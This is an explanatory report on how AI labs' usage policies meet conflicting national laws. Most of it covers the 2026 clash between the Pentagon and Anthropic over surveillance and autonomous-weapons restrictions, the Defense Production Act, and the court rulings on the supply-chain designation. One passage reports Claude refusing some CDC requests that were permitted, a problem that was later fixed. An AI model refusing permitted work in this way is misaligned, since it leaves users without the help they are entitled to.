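# Can an AI Lab Keep One Global Usage Policy When National Laws Compel Different Things?

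## What is a usage policy, and what does it mean to compel a lab?

AI labs, the companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI models, publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, that set out what customers may and may not do with those models. A lab generally writes one policy and applies it in the dozens of countries where it sells. Many of those countries have laws that let the government order a lab to supply a model, withhold it, hand over records or change how the product works. These orders sometimes conflict with the lab's policy or with each other.

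Usage policies are older than AI. Websites, cloud providers and employers have long had them, and some public libraries with 3D printers forbid patrons from printing untraceable guns. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 AI developers, 19 of them based in the United States, and counted 127 different prohibited uses. Twenty-six of the 30 explicitly banned disinformation or misinformation, but only seven named weapons and only seven named surveillance. Armies and police forces are likely to want those last two uses, so in 2024 some labs had many more prohibitions to defend against a government than others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the longest list of any developer that keeps its models closed, with 69 prohibited uses.

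A usage policy binds the customers who accept it because it is part of a contract. A lab includes the policy in its terms of service or, if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run and alter it), in the license. The policy does not bind a state, and a lab cannot use its own terms of service as a defense against a statute.

### Where the rules sit

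A lab's published usage policy is only one of the places where its rules take effect. Klyman distinguished it from the policies that govern the model's behavior, which labs carry out through training and filters, and from the contracts labs sign with cloud companies and other distributors. For dealings with governments, it helps to divide the rules more finely, into contract terms, trained behavior, filters and monitoring, access rules, and data handling. A state order usually affects only one or two of these levels.

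Anthropic has rules at all five. Its current policy took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

The contract level is the text of the policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using Claude to design weapons, track people without their consent, or pick out content for a government to censor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make compliance with the policy a condition of using the service. The terms around the policy already vary. Under one version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the user's contract is with the American parent company, and under a parallel version (2025), it is with an Irish subsidiary. Both include the acceptable use policy. Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, has carried a version of the commercial terms under which federal agencies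 need to follow only federal law in their data-processing duties, though the usage policy still applies to them. Anthropic also reserves the right to tailor the usage policy's restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate.

A model's trained behavior applies whether or not anybody has read the contract. Labs commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them refuse requests that the policy forbids. Klyman notes that the developers of Claude 3 also tested for the opposite error, in which the model refuses a harmless request it mistakes for a violation. A newer case is Anthropic's ban on sustained, needless cruelty toward its models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), Claude may end extreme conversations of this sort by itself. Trained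 rules are awkward to vary by country because the same weights are used everywhere. A lab that wants different behavior in one country has to train another model or give the existing one different instructions there.

Filters and monitoring operate around the model. Anthropic has automatic safeguards that can block an output in real time, and a Safeguards Team that looks for violations and can warn, throttle or cut off a customer. In the broad sense, a safeguard is any measure that enforces the rules, including trained refusals. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the new policy text with the previous version and finds that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation, but may now act if it suspects one. Customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programs, so two customers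 in the same city can already face different filters under the same policy.

Access rules determine who may use the model and from where. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion in its Supported Regions Policy to companies more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the law of the home country can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule as clarified in November 2026 also covers entities controlled by people or organizations in an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore excluded, even though a Singaporean company there is allowed access. This private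 rule applies to a company wherever it operates, as some states' laws do.

Data handling covers where the lab processes and stores what users type, and how long the lab keeps it. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two settings for where the model runs, "global" (the default) and "us", available to developers who use Anthropic's own interface. For other places, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* presents regional options, including country-specific ones in Europe through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as a way to meet local residency requirements.

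Even before any government intervenes, a single usage policy can apply differently across countries and customers. Some clauses are fixed. Anthropic, for example, treats anyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction". Other clauses depend on local law. Anthropic's users may not break the laws of their own jurisdiction, and if local law conflicts with the company's requirements for high-risk uses such as medical advice or credit decisions, they should follow local law. OpenAI has had what it calls a universal set of policies since October 2025, but its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, require company approval for national security uses and allow case-by-case exceptions for selected partners. The question of whether a lab can keep one global policy is most useful when asked about the fixed clauses and the safeguards behind them, because the clauses that defer to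 local law are designed to vary.

### Five kinds of demand

A government compels a lab when it uses a legal order or the threat of state punishment to make the lab do what it would otherwise refuse. A government that dislikes a usage policy and buys from a competitor is acting as a customer. It starts to compel when it uses powers that no customer has. The difference can be hard to see when a government with those powers is also the lab's customer. For example, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in an automated tracker of company policies, reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

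State demands on labs fall into five kinds, and each tends to land on particular levels of the lab's rules.

| Demand | An example of the power | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the model | A rated order: under the US Defense Production Act, a supplier must put it ahead of other customers | Contract terms, access rules |
| Withhold the model | An export control that bars delivery to certain countries or nationalities | Access rules |
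| Hand over information | An intelligence or police order for a user's conversations | Data handling |
| Change the product | A technical capability notice: a British or Australian order that a provider build or keep the ability to assist the authorities | Filters and monitoring, data handling |
| Meet local rules on data and output | Data localization (a duty to store or process data inside the country), or a list of banned content | Data handling, filters, trained behavior |

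Some kinds of compulsion are easier for outsiders to see than others. If a state makes a lab withhold a model, customers notice the same day. If a state orders a lab to hand over a user's records, the text of the usage policy can stay the same, and the user may never learn of the order. A lab can therefore publish one global policy while its practice differs by country, and outsiders won't discover this by comparing the published texts.

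Local rules on output overlap most directly with a lab's own usage policy. Klyman (2024) found that the EU's AI Act requires labs to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but does not require them to enforce those policies or to ban any particular use. China's interim measures of 2023 go further, obliging providers to stop illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service. Chinese guidance from February 2024 also lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including "subvert[ing] state power". A lab that forbids its customers to use its models for censorship, as Anthropic does, could hardly serve the Chinese public without itself censoring for the state.

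### A test for conflict

Two countries' laws conflict only when one requires something that the other prohibits. If one country bans AI advice on gambling and another allows but does not require it, a lab can ban such advice in both countries without breaking either law.

For the states whose laws apply to a lab, let *R*(i) be the set of acts that state i requires of the lab, and *F*(j) the set of acts that state j forbids. A single global policy is possible only if no *R*(i) shares an act with any *F*(j). An exclusive duty adds to both sets. For example, a state that requires data to be stored only on its own soil also forbids storing it anywhere else, so two such states conflict over the same data even though both require storage.

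When the test fails, the lab can try a fork, meaning a separate version of the rules, the safeguards or the model for one country or customer. Each version then falls under fewer laws, and the fork works if every version passes the test for the laws that apply to it. Whether this works depends on what each law covers. A law that covers service within a territory applies only to the version offered there, while a law that covers the company itself, because it has its seat or enough business in the state, applies to every version. Lawyers call a law extraterritorial when it binds conduct outside the state that made it.

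Laws that depend on the user's nationality pose another problem. Foreigners live everywhere, including in the lab's own country, so giving each country its own version does not separate foreigners from citizens. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company disabled both worldwide. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users*. Separate versions for each country would not have satisfied this order, even if no other state had demanded the models.

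### An invented example

Suppose a lab serves two countries. Country A requires it to keep records of users' conversations for at least 30 days so that investigators can trace crimes. To protect privacy, Country B forbids it to keep them for more than 7 days. No single retention period satisfies both laws, because A's minimum is longer than B's maximum. If both countries had set maximums, of 30 and 7 days, the lab could have satisfied both by keeping records for 7 days everywhere.

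A fork solves it. The lab keeps records of users in A for 30 days and of users in B for 7. Each law covers only service within its own territory, so each version answers to one law on retention. (If A's law also covered its citizens abroad, the trouble would return with the first citizen of A who logged in from B.)

Suppose a third state, C, where the lab has its headquarters, orders the lab to disclose certain users' records, wherever they are stored. B forbids anyone to transfer its residents' records to a foreign authority. The version for A still passes the test, provided A doesn't object to disclosure. The version for B fails because B's law protects its users' records while C's law binds the company that runs it. Moving the servers into B doesn't help, because C's order covers records held anywhere. Splitting the service into more versions doesn't help either, because they would all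 belong to the same company. The conflict remains as long as the lab holds any records of its users in B.

If the lab deleted conversations in B as soon as they ended, it would have none there to hand over under C's order. But it could then no longer check a user's past conversations for signs of misuse, so it would avoid the conflict by giving up one of its own safeguards. C could also respond by requiring the lab to keep records.

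### Four responses

A lab under conflicting or unwelcome demands can adopt one rule strict enough for everyone, make a fork, withdraw, or refuse.

A single strict rule, such as Anthropic's definition of a minor, is the simplest to run. A lab can use one whenever the legal demands all push in the same direction, as when two laws set different maximums and the lab follows the lower one. However, users in permissive countries lose something that their own law allows. A fork, with different rules for different countries, spares those users but leaves the lab with several sets of rules to maintain. A government that sees a looser version elsewhere also knows that the lab is able to make one.

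Withdrawal means ending a service in a country, or everywhere, instead of changing it. It works by removing a state's law from the test, so its success again depends on how that law defines whom it covers. If the invented lab leaves B, it collects no new records there and deletes the old ones within 7 days. Ending service to customers in C would not remove C's law from the test, because that law applies to the lab through its headquarters, so the lab would have to move the company.

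A lab can refuse an order in court, by asking a judge to strike it down or narrow it, or outside court, by declining to comply and accepting the punishment. Anthropic first refused the Pentagon outside court, by declining to change its terms. A lab that refuses one state on its own principles may be breaking only that state's law, or no law if the demand had no legal basis. The invented lab, however, breaks B's law if it gives C the records and disobeys C if it protects them, so it must choose which state to refuse unless a court or one of the two governments gives way.

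## Can a government order a lab to supply its model on the government's terms?

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War, lets the US government order companies to supply it. The government's power to put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers is well established and would apply to a lab. It is an open question whether the government can also make the lab drop its usage policy, and an order to retrain the model would have an even weaker legal basis.

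### What the Act allows

Congress let four of the original Act's seven titles expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The government therefore can't use today's Act to seize a model's weights outright. Of the three titles that remain, Title III funds loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes one recent use, funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The other two titles, I and VII, matter more for AI labs.

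Title I contains the power to give orders. Its main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), allows the President to do three things.

The President can require a company to perform defense contracts before all others, and agencies do this by placing rated orders. They regularly use this power, including for software and IT services (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). A lab that received a rated order would have to give the military's requests priority for computing time, but the military would get the same model as everyone else. Orders like this from two governments would conflict if the lab lacked the capacity to fill both.

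The President can also make a company accept a contract it would have turned down, if he finds the company capable of doing the work. And he can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. During the Korean War, the government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that presidents have otherwise barely used allocation since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had little occasion to decide what "conditions" covers.

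Title I requires the President to make two findings first, but only when he uses it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as that the material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. An order to one lab on behalf of one customer probably doesn't control general distribution, so the lab probably couldn't contest it by pointing to competitors and arguing that its model isn't scarce.

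A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large lab, but its executives would take the risk of prosecution seriously.

Title VII lets the government gather information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make companies report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein thinks the order set a precedent that helps both sides. A lab can hardly argue now that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but it can point out that the government used the Act only to require reports, which is far less than requiring a lab to supply its model.

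### The same model without the restrictions

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic over the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its Pentagon contract. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished two possible demands in an analysis published the next day. The government could require Anthropic to supply Claude without the contract's restrictions, or to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer had them.

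The first demand would impose an any-lawful-use clause by order, letting the military use the model for anything the law allows, whatever the usage policy says. Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the government would be demanding an existing product on new terms or a new product. The Act gives the President broad control over existing products, but it is unclear whether he can order a company to supply something it doesn't make.

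The government could argue that deleting contract terms doesn't change the product, because the model keeps the same weights and capabilities and the buyer only stops promising to avoid certain uses. It could also argue that the President would not be finding a vast new power in an obscure clause, since Congress expressly allowed him to allocate services on the conditions he chooses, and directing private industry is the purpose of the whole Act. The government could add that Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its usage policy for certain government customers, and that if the company can change the terms without creating a new product, the President can too.

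Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells, since it offers nobody a version of Claude without them. On this view, the government is demanding a new product, and the Act does not clearly let it do so. Baker has argued that Congress should have said so plainly if it meant to make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply. The major questions doctrine supports the same reading, because it leads courts to doubt that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly granted it. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Anthropic could also argue that the power to set conditions came from dividing scarce metals among buyers, and that Congress was not thinking of a seller's limits on what a buyer may do.

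Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item or service the supplier doesn't provide. A lab could invoke the first ground by arguing that its usage policy is one of those terms. The more customers a lab has excused from a restriction, the harder it is to call that restriction an established term, so a lab with one global policy would have a better case than a lab that negotiates each contract separately.

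However, these are only default rules. The Commerce Department can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway, and the government could rely on its allocation power instead of placing a rated order. The dispute would then depend on the wording of the statute. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein believes the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. That reading seems fair for such a narrow demand, because the lab would not have to build anything.

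Even if the government won, the order would change only the contract. Trained refusals and filters could still block a task that the contract now allowed.

An order to switch off the filters would fall between Rozenshtein's two demands. Anthropic already adjusts its safeguards for verified customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, so the government could argue that the company already supplies a model with lighter filters. The company could reply that it has adjusted them for verified customers doing defensive and scientific work, and never for weapons or surveillance. Each time a lab varies its safeguards, it creates another version that the government can call an existing product.

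### A retrained model

An order to retrain the model would need a more ambitious reading of the Act, though the text offers some support. The Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model could count as that. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that agencies can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. A lab couldn't claim to be incapable of the work, since labs retrain models all the time.

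The government would also start from a stronger legal position than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly gives the government power over industry.

But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the old model under a new contract does. This strengthens Baker's objection and the case for using the default right to reject an order for a service the company doesn't perform. The major questions doctrine also becomes a bigger problem for the government the further its demand goes beyond priority access to something already on sale. Rozenshtein suspects that courts may refuse to read even an express power as allowing the government to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

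Retraining also raises a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects companies as well as people from being forced to express views they reject. If a lab's training choices are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, then an order to remove a model's refusals forces the lab to express values it doesn't hold. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle goes. The government could reply that a tool for analyzing intelligence inside a military network isn't addressed to the public, and that nobody would mistake its output for the lab's opinions. The law is unsettled, but the lab's argument would probably be weaker against the first demand, because contract terms about what customers may do are harder to describe as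 speech.

The government might instead ask for the weights so that it could retrain the model itself. A lab with closed models doesn't ordinarily sell its weights, so it could again object that the order is for an item it doesn't supply. But the weights already exist, so the government would have a stronger reply than when it asks for a model that nobody has trained.

A lab that received a formal order would probably obey under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Many disputes may never get that far. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and Baker has made the same point about the Act in general. Legal uncertainty helps the government, because the lab must decide what to do before it knows whether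 the order would be lawful. Hegseth's threat was weaker because he was also calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It is hard to argue that a company's technology is both a danger to the military and so essential that the company must supply it.

### The expiry date and the House bill

Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has renewed it at least 53 times, recently for short periods. The Act lapsed after September 30, 2025, and a law that November extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense bill extended it again in December, to September 30, 2026, according to the updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions are permanent, but section 4511 expires with the rest of the Act.

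The Act now expires on December 11, 2026. A stopgap spending law set that date; its text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaces September 30 with December 11 in the Act's expiry clause. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48; it took effect when the President signed it on September 2. Unless Congress acts again, the President loses his Title I powers after December 11. A lab would be unwise to plan around a lapse, because the one in 2025 ended in its second month and an earlier one, which began in October 1990, ended the following August.

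The next defense bill may renew the Act for longer. The House version, which passed 216–212, would extend it through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), urged them to agree on a final text.

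A separate bill, H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would allow the use of Title I only to address a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present the President needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defense, and the bill would also delete "or appropriate". Representative Davidson of Ohio introduced the bill on February 25, 2026, with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. As of August 13 nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

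The Congressional Research Service interprets the emergency condition as limiting all of Title I. Under that interpretation, the Pentagon could not use the Act to settle an ordinary contract dispute with a lab. But the President could still declare an emergency, and presidents have done so often enough that dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time.

The bill also has a drafting problem, because it places the new condition in the same subsection as the two findings about scarce materials. That subsection applies only when the President controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Read literally, the condition would not apply to an order to a single lab. Another clause might even weaken a lab's position, because it would let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If an advanced AI model counted as a critical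 technology, an agency might set aside the right to reject an order.

These changes may not survive. Davidson filed the text of H.R. 7688 as an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House's draft of the defense bill. But the House adopted a different renewal amendment by voice vote, from Representative Hill of Arkansas, which is listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The main clause of Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, as filed, changes the expiry year from 2026 to 2031. The House therefore seems to have chosen five more years of Title I without the emergency condition.

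### Emergency supply powers elsewhere

The EU, China and the Netherlands also have supply powers, but these fit a commercial AI service less well than Title I does. None of the three is publicly known to have used them against an AI lab.

The EU's power is the mildest because it doesn't compel companies to accept orders. Its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, has applied since May 29, 2026. Once the Council of member states' governments declares that a crisis has severely disrupted the single market, the European Commission can ask companies to prioritize certain orders for crisis-relevant goods. A company may decline if it gives its reasons, but if it accepts, the order takes precedence over its other obligations. The regulation covers services as well as goods, but these priority requests concern goods, so they probably don't cover a model that customers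 use over the internet.

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows far more, but only after the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has decided to mobilize in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. The state can then requisition civilian resources from organizations and individuals in return for compensation. It can also take control of whole sectors, including telecommunications and information networks. The law as enacted does not name AI models, but these powers look broad enough to cover a model running on servers in China. They matter mainly for Chinese labs, since Anthropic, for example, does not offer its models there.

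On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The act lets ministers intervene to keep essential goods available for emergencies. The minister gained the power to block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, while normal production continued. He did not order it to deliver chips to anyone. The act concerns goods, so a government would have to stretch it to cover access to an AI model.

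The case shows how a second state can respond to such an order. Within days, China banned chip exports from Nexperia's factory there, and European carmakers began to run short. The Dutch minister could control the company's decisions in Nijmegen but could not make the Chinese factory ship chips. He suspended his order on November 19, 2025, after talks with Beijing.

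## What happened when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions?

Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026 with an order under the Defense Production Act or a supply-chain risk designation, a US finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government work on security grounds. He chose the designation and based it on two statutes. A federal court in California has since held it unlawful under one of them, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld it under the other.

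### The clause and the two exceptions

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own models, called Claude Gov, and its own usage policy. This policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, such as a strike in which Claude itself picks the target and launches the weapon.

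Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had a Claude model running on its own systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If the military had violated either prohibition, Anthropic would probably not have found out on its own.

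The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides began to discuss offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

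On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told the department to put any-lawful-use language into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have violated the department's own policy.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

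### Who decides what the military may do with a model?

Hegseth argued that the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, because the President and the public, not technology executives, decide what the armed forces do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the official case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He argued that terms stricter than the law gave the company an "operational veto", and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation, and had become hostile in the press.

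The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

Amodei replied that military decisions belong to the department, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. He opposed using Claude in autonomous weapons because it was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it seems to, since the law may permit surveillance that was previously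 impossible. Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason, telling the California court that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The complaint about an approval role has some merit. Michael later said that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would need to call the company in real time for an exception to either rule. Commanders would find it much harder to plan around a call with an unpredictable outcome than around a fixed rule. But Anthropic offered the call as a way to relax a rule, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company had sought any other say in operations.

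The complaint about the active operation is weaker. In a comment to a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

### What the government banned

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next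 day.

| Measure | What it barred | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| The President's post | Any use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Unlawful retaliation (California, August 27) |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | Unlawful (California, August 27) |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Anthropic products in procurements for national security systems | Unlawful (California, August 27) |
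| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work | Lawful (Washington, September 25) |

The formal designation is much narrower than the two posts. Lin suspended the measures on March 26 in a preliminary injunction that gave examples of how far the posts reached (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Under the posts, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have served as a defense contractor. Under section 4713, a contractor has to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon but may use it in the rest of its business. Lin also noted that the government had never applied the label to an American company.

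### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress lets only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit review actions under section 4713. Lin's court could consider the other three measures, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company that claims retaliation has to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, but the government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same regardless of the speech. Lin's evidence of motive came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company became hostile in the press.

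The government answered that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would have done so even if the company had never spoken in public. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract, which she took as a concession that accepting the clause on February 27 would not have prevented the designation. Second, the two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Anthropic and raised no supply-chain concern. The first reason seems weaker, because Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by agreeing, whatever his lawyers argued months later.

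Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering covert acts and hacks, and saw no sign that a supplier who argues openly about contract terms would turn to sabotage. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access models already on military systems. It still worried that the company might poison a future version, but many other software suppliers could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

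The procedure was faulty too. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

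Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court was less receptive from the start, refusing in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of managing military procurement during an active conflict.

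On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function. Anthropic argued that these words imply bad intent, but the majority disagreed. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case. On this reading, Anthropic's conduct can fall under the statute whatever its motive.

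The text of section 4713 gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list of harmful acts.

The majority then found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had drawn a different conclusion from one of the refusals, in which Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

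This part of the ruling matters for every lab that trains its models to refuse some requests, because it treats a safeguard as evidence of a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply equally to a competitor's model. The Pentagon still has to find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the judges deferred heavily to it on national security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War, as the administration calls Hegseth, must decide how to balance the competing risks.

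The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough, since the statute lets an agency act first when national security is urgent.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read the same words together with their legislative history and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2026) also argues, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority relied too much on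 a dictionary and that Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind weighs against the majority's reading.

### How both rulings can stand

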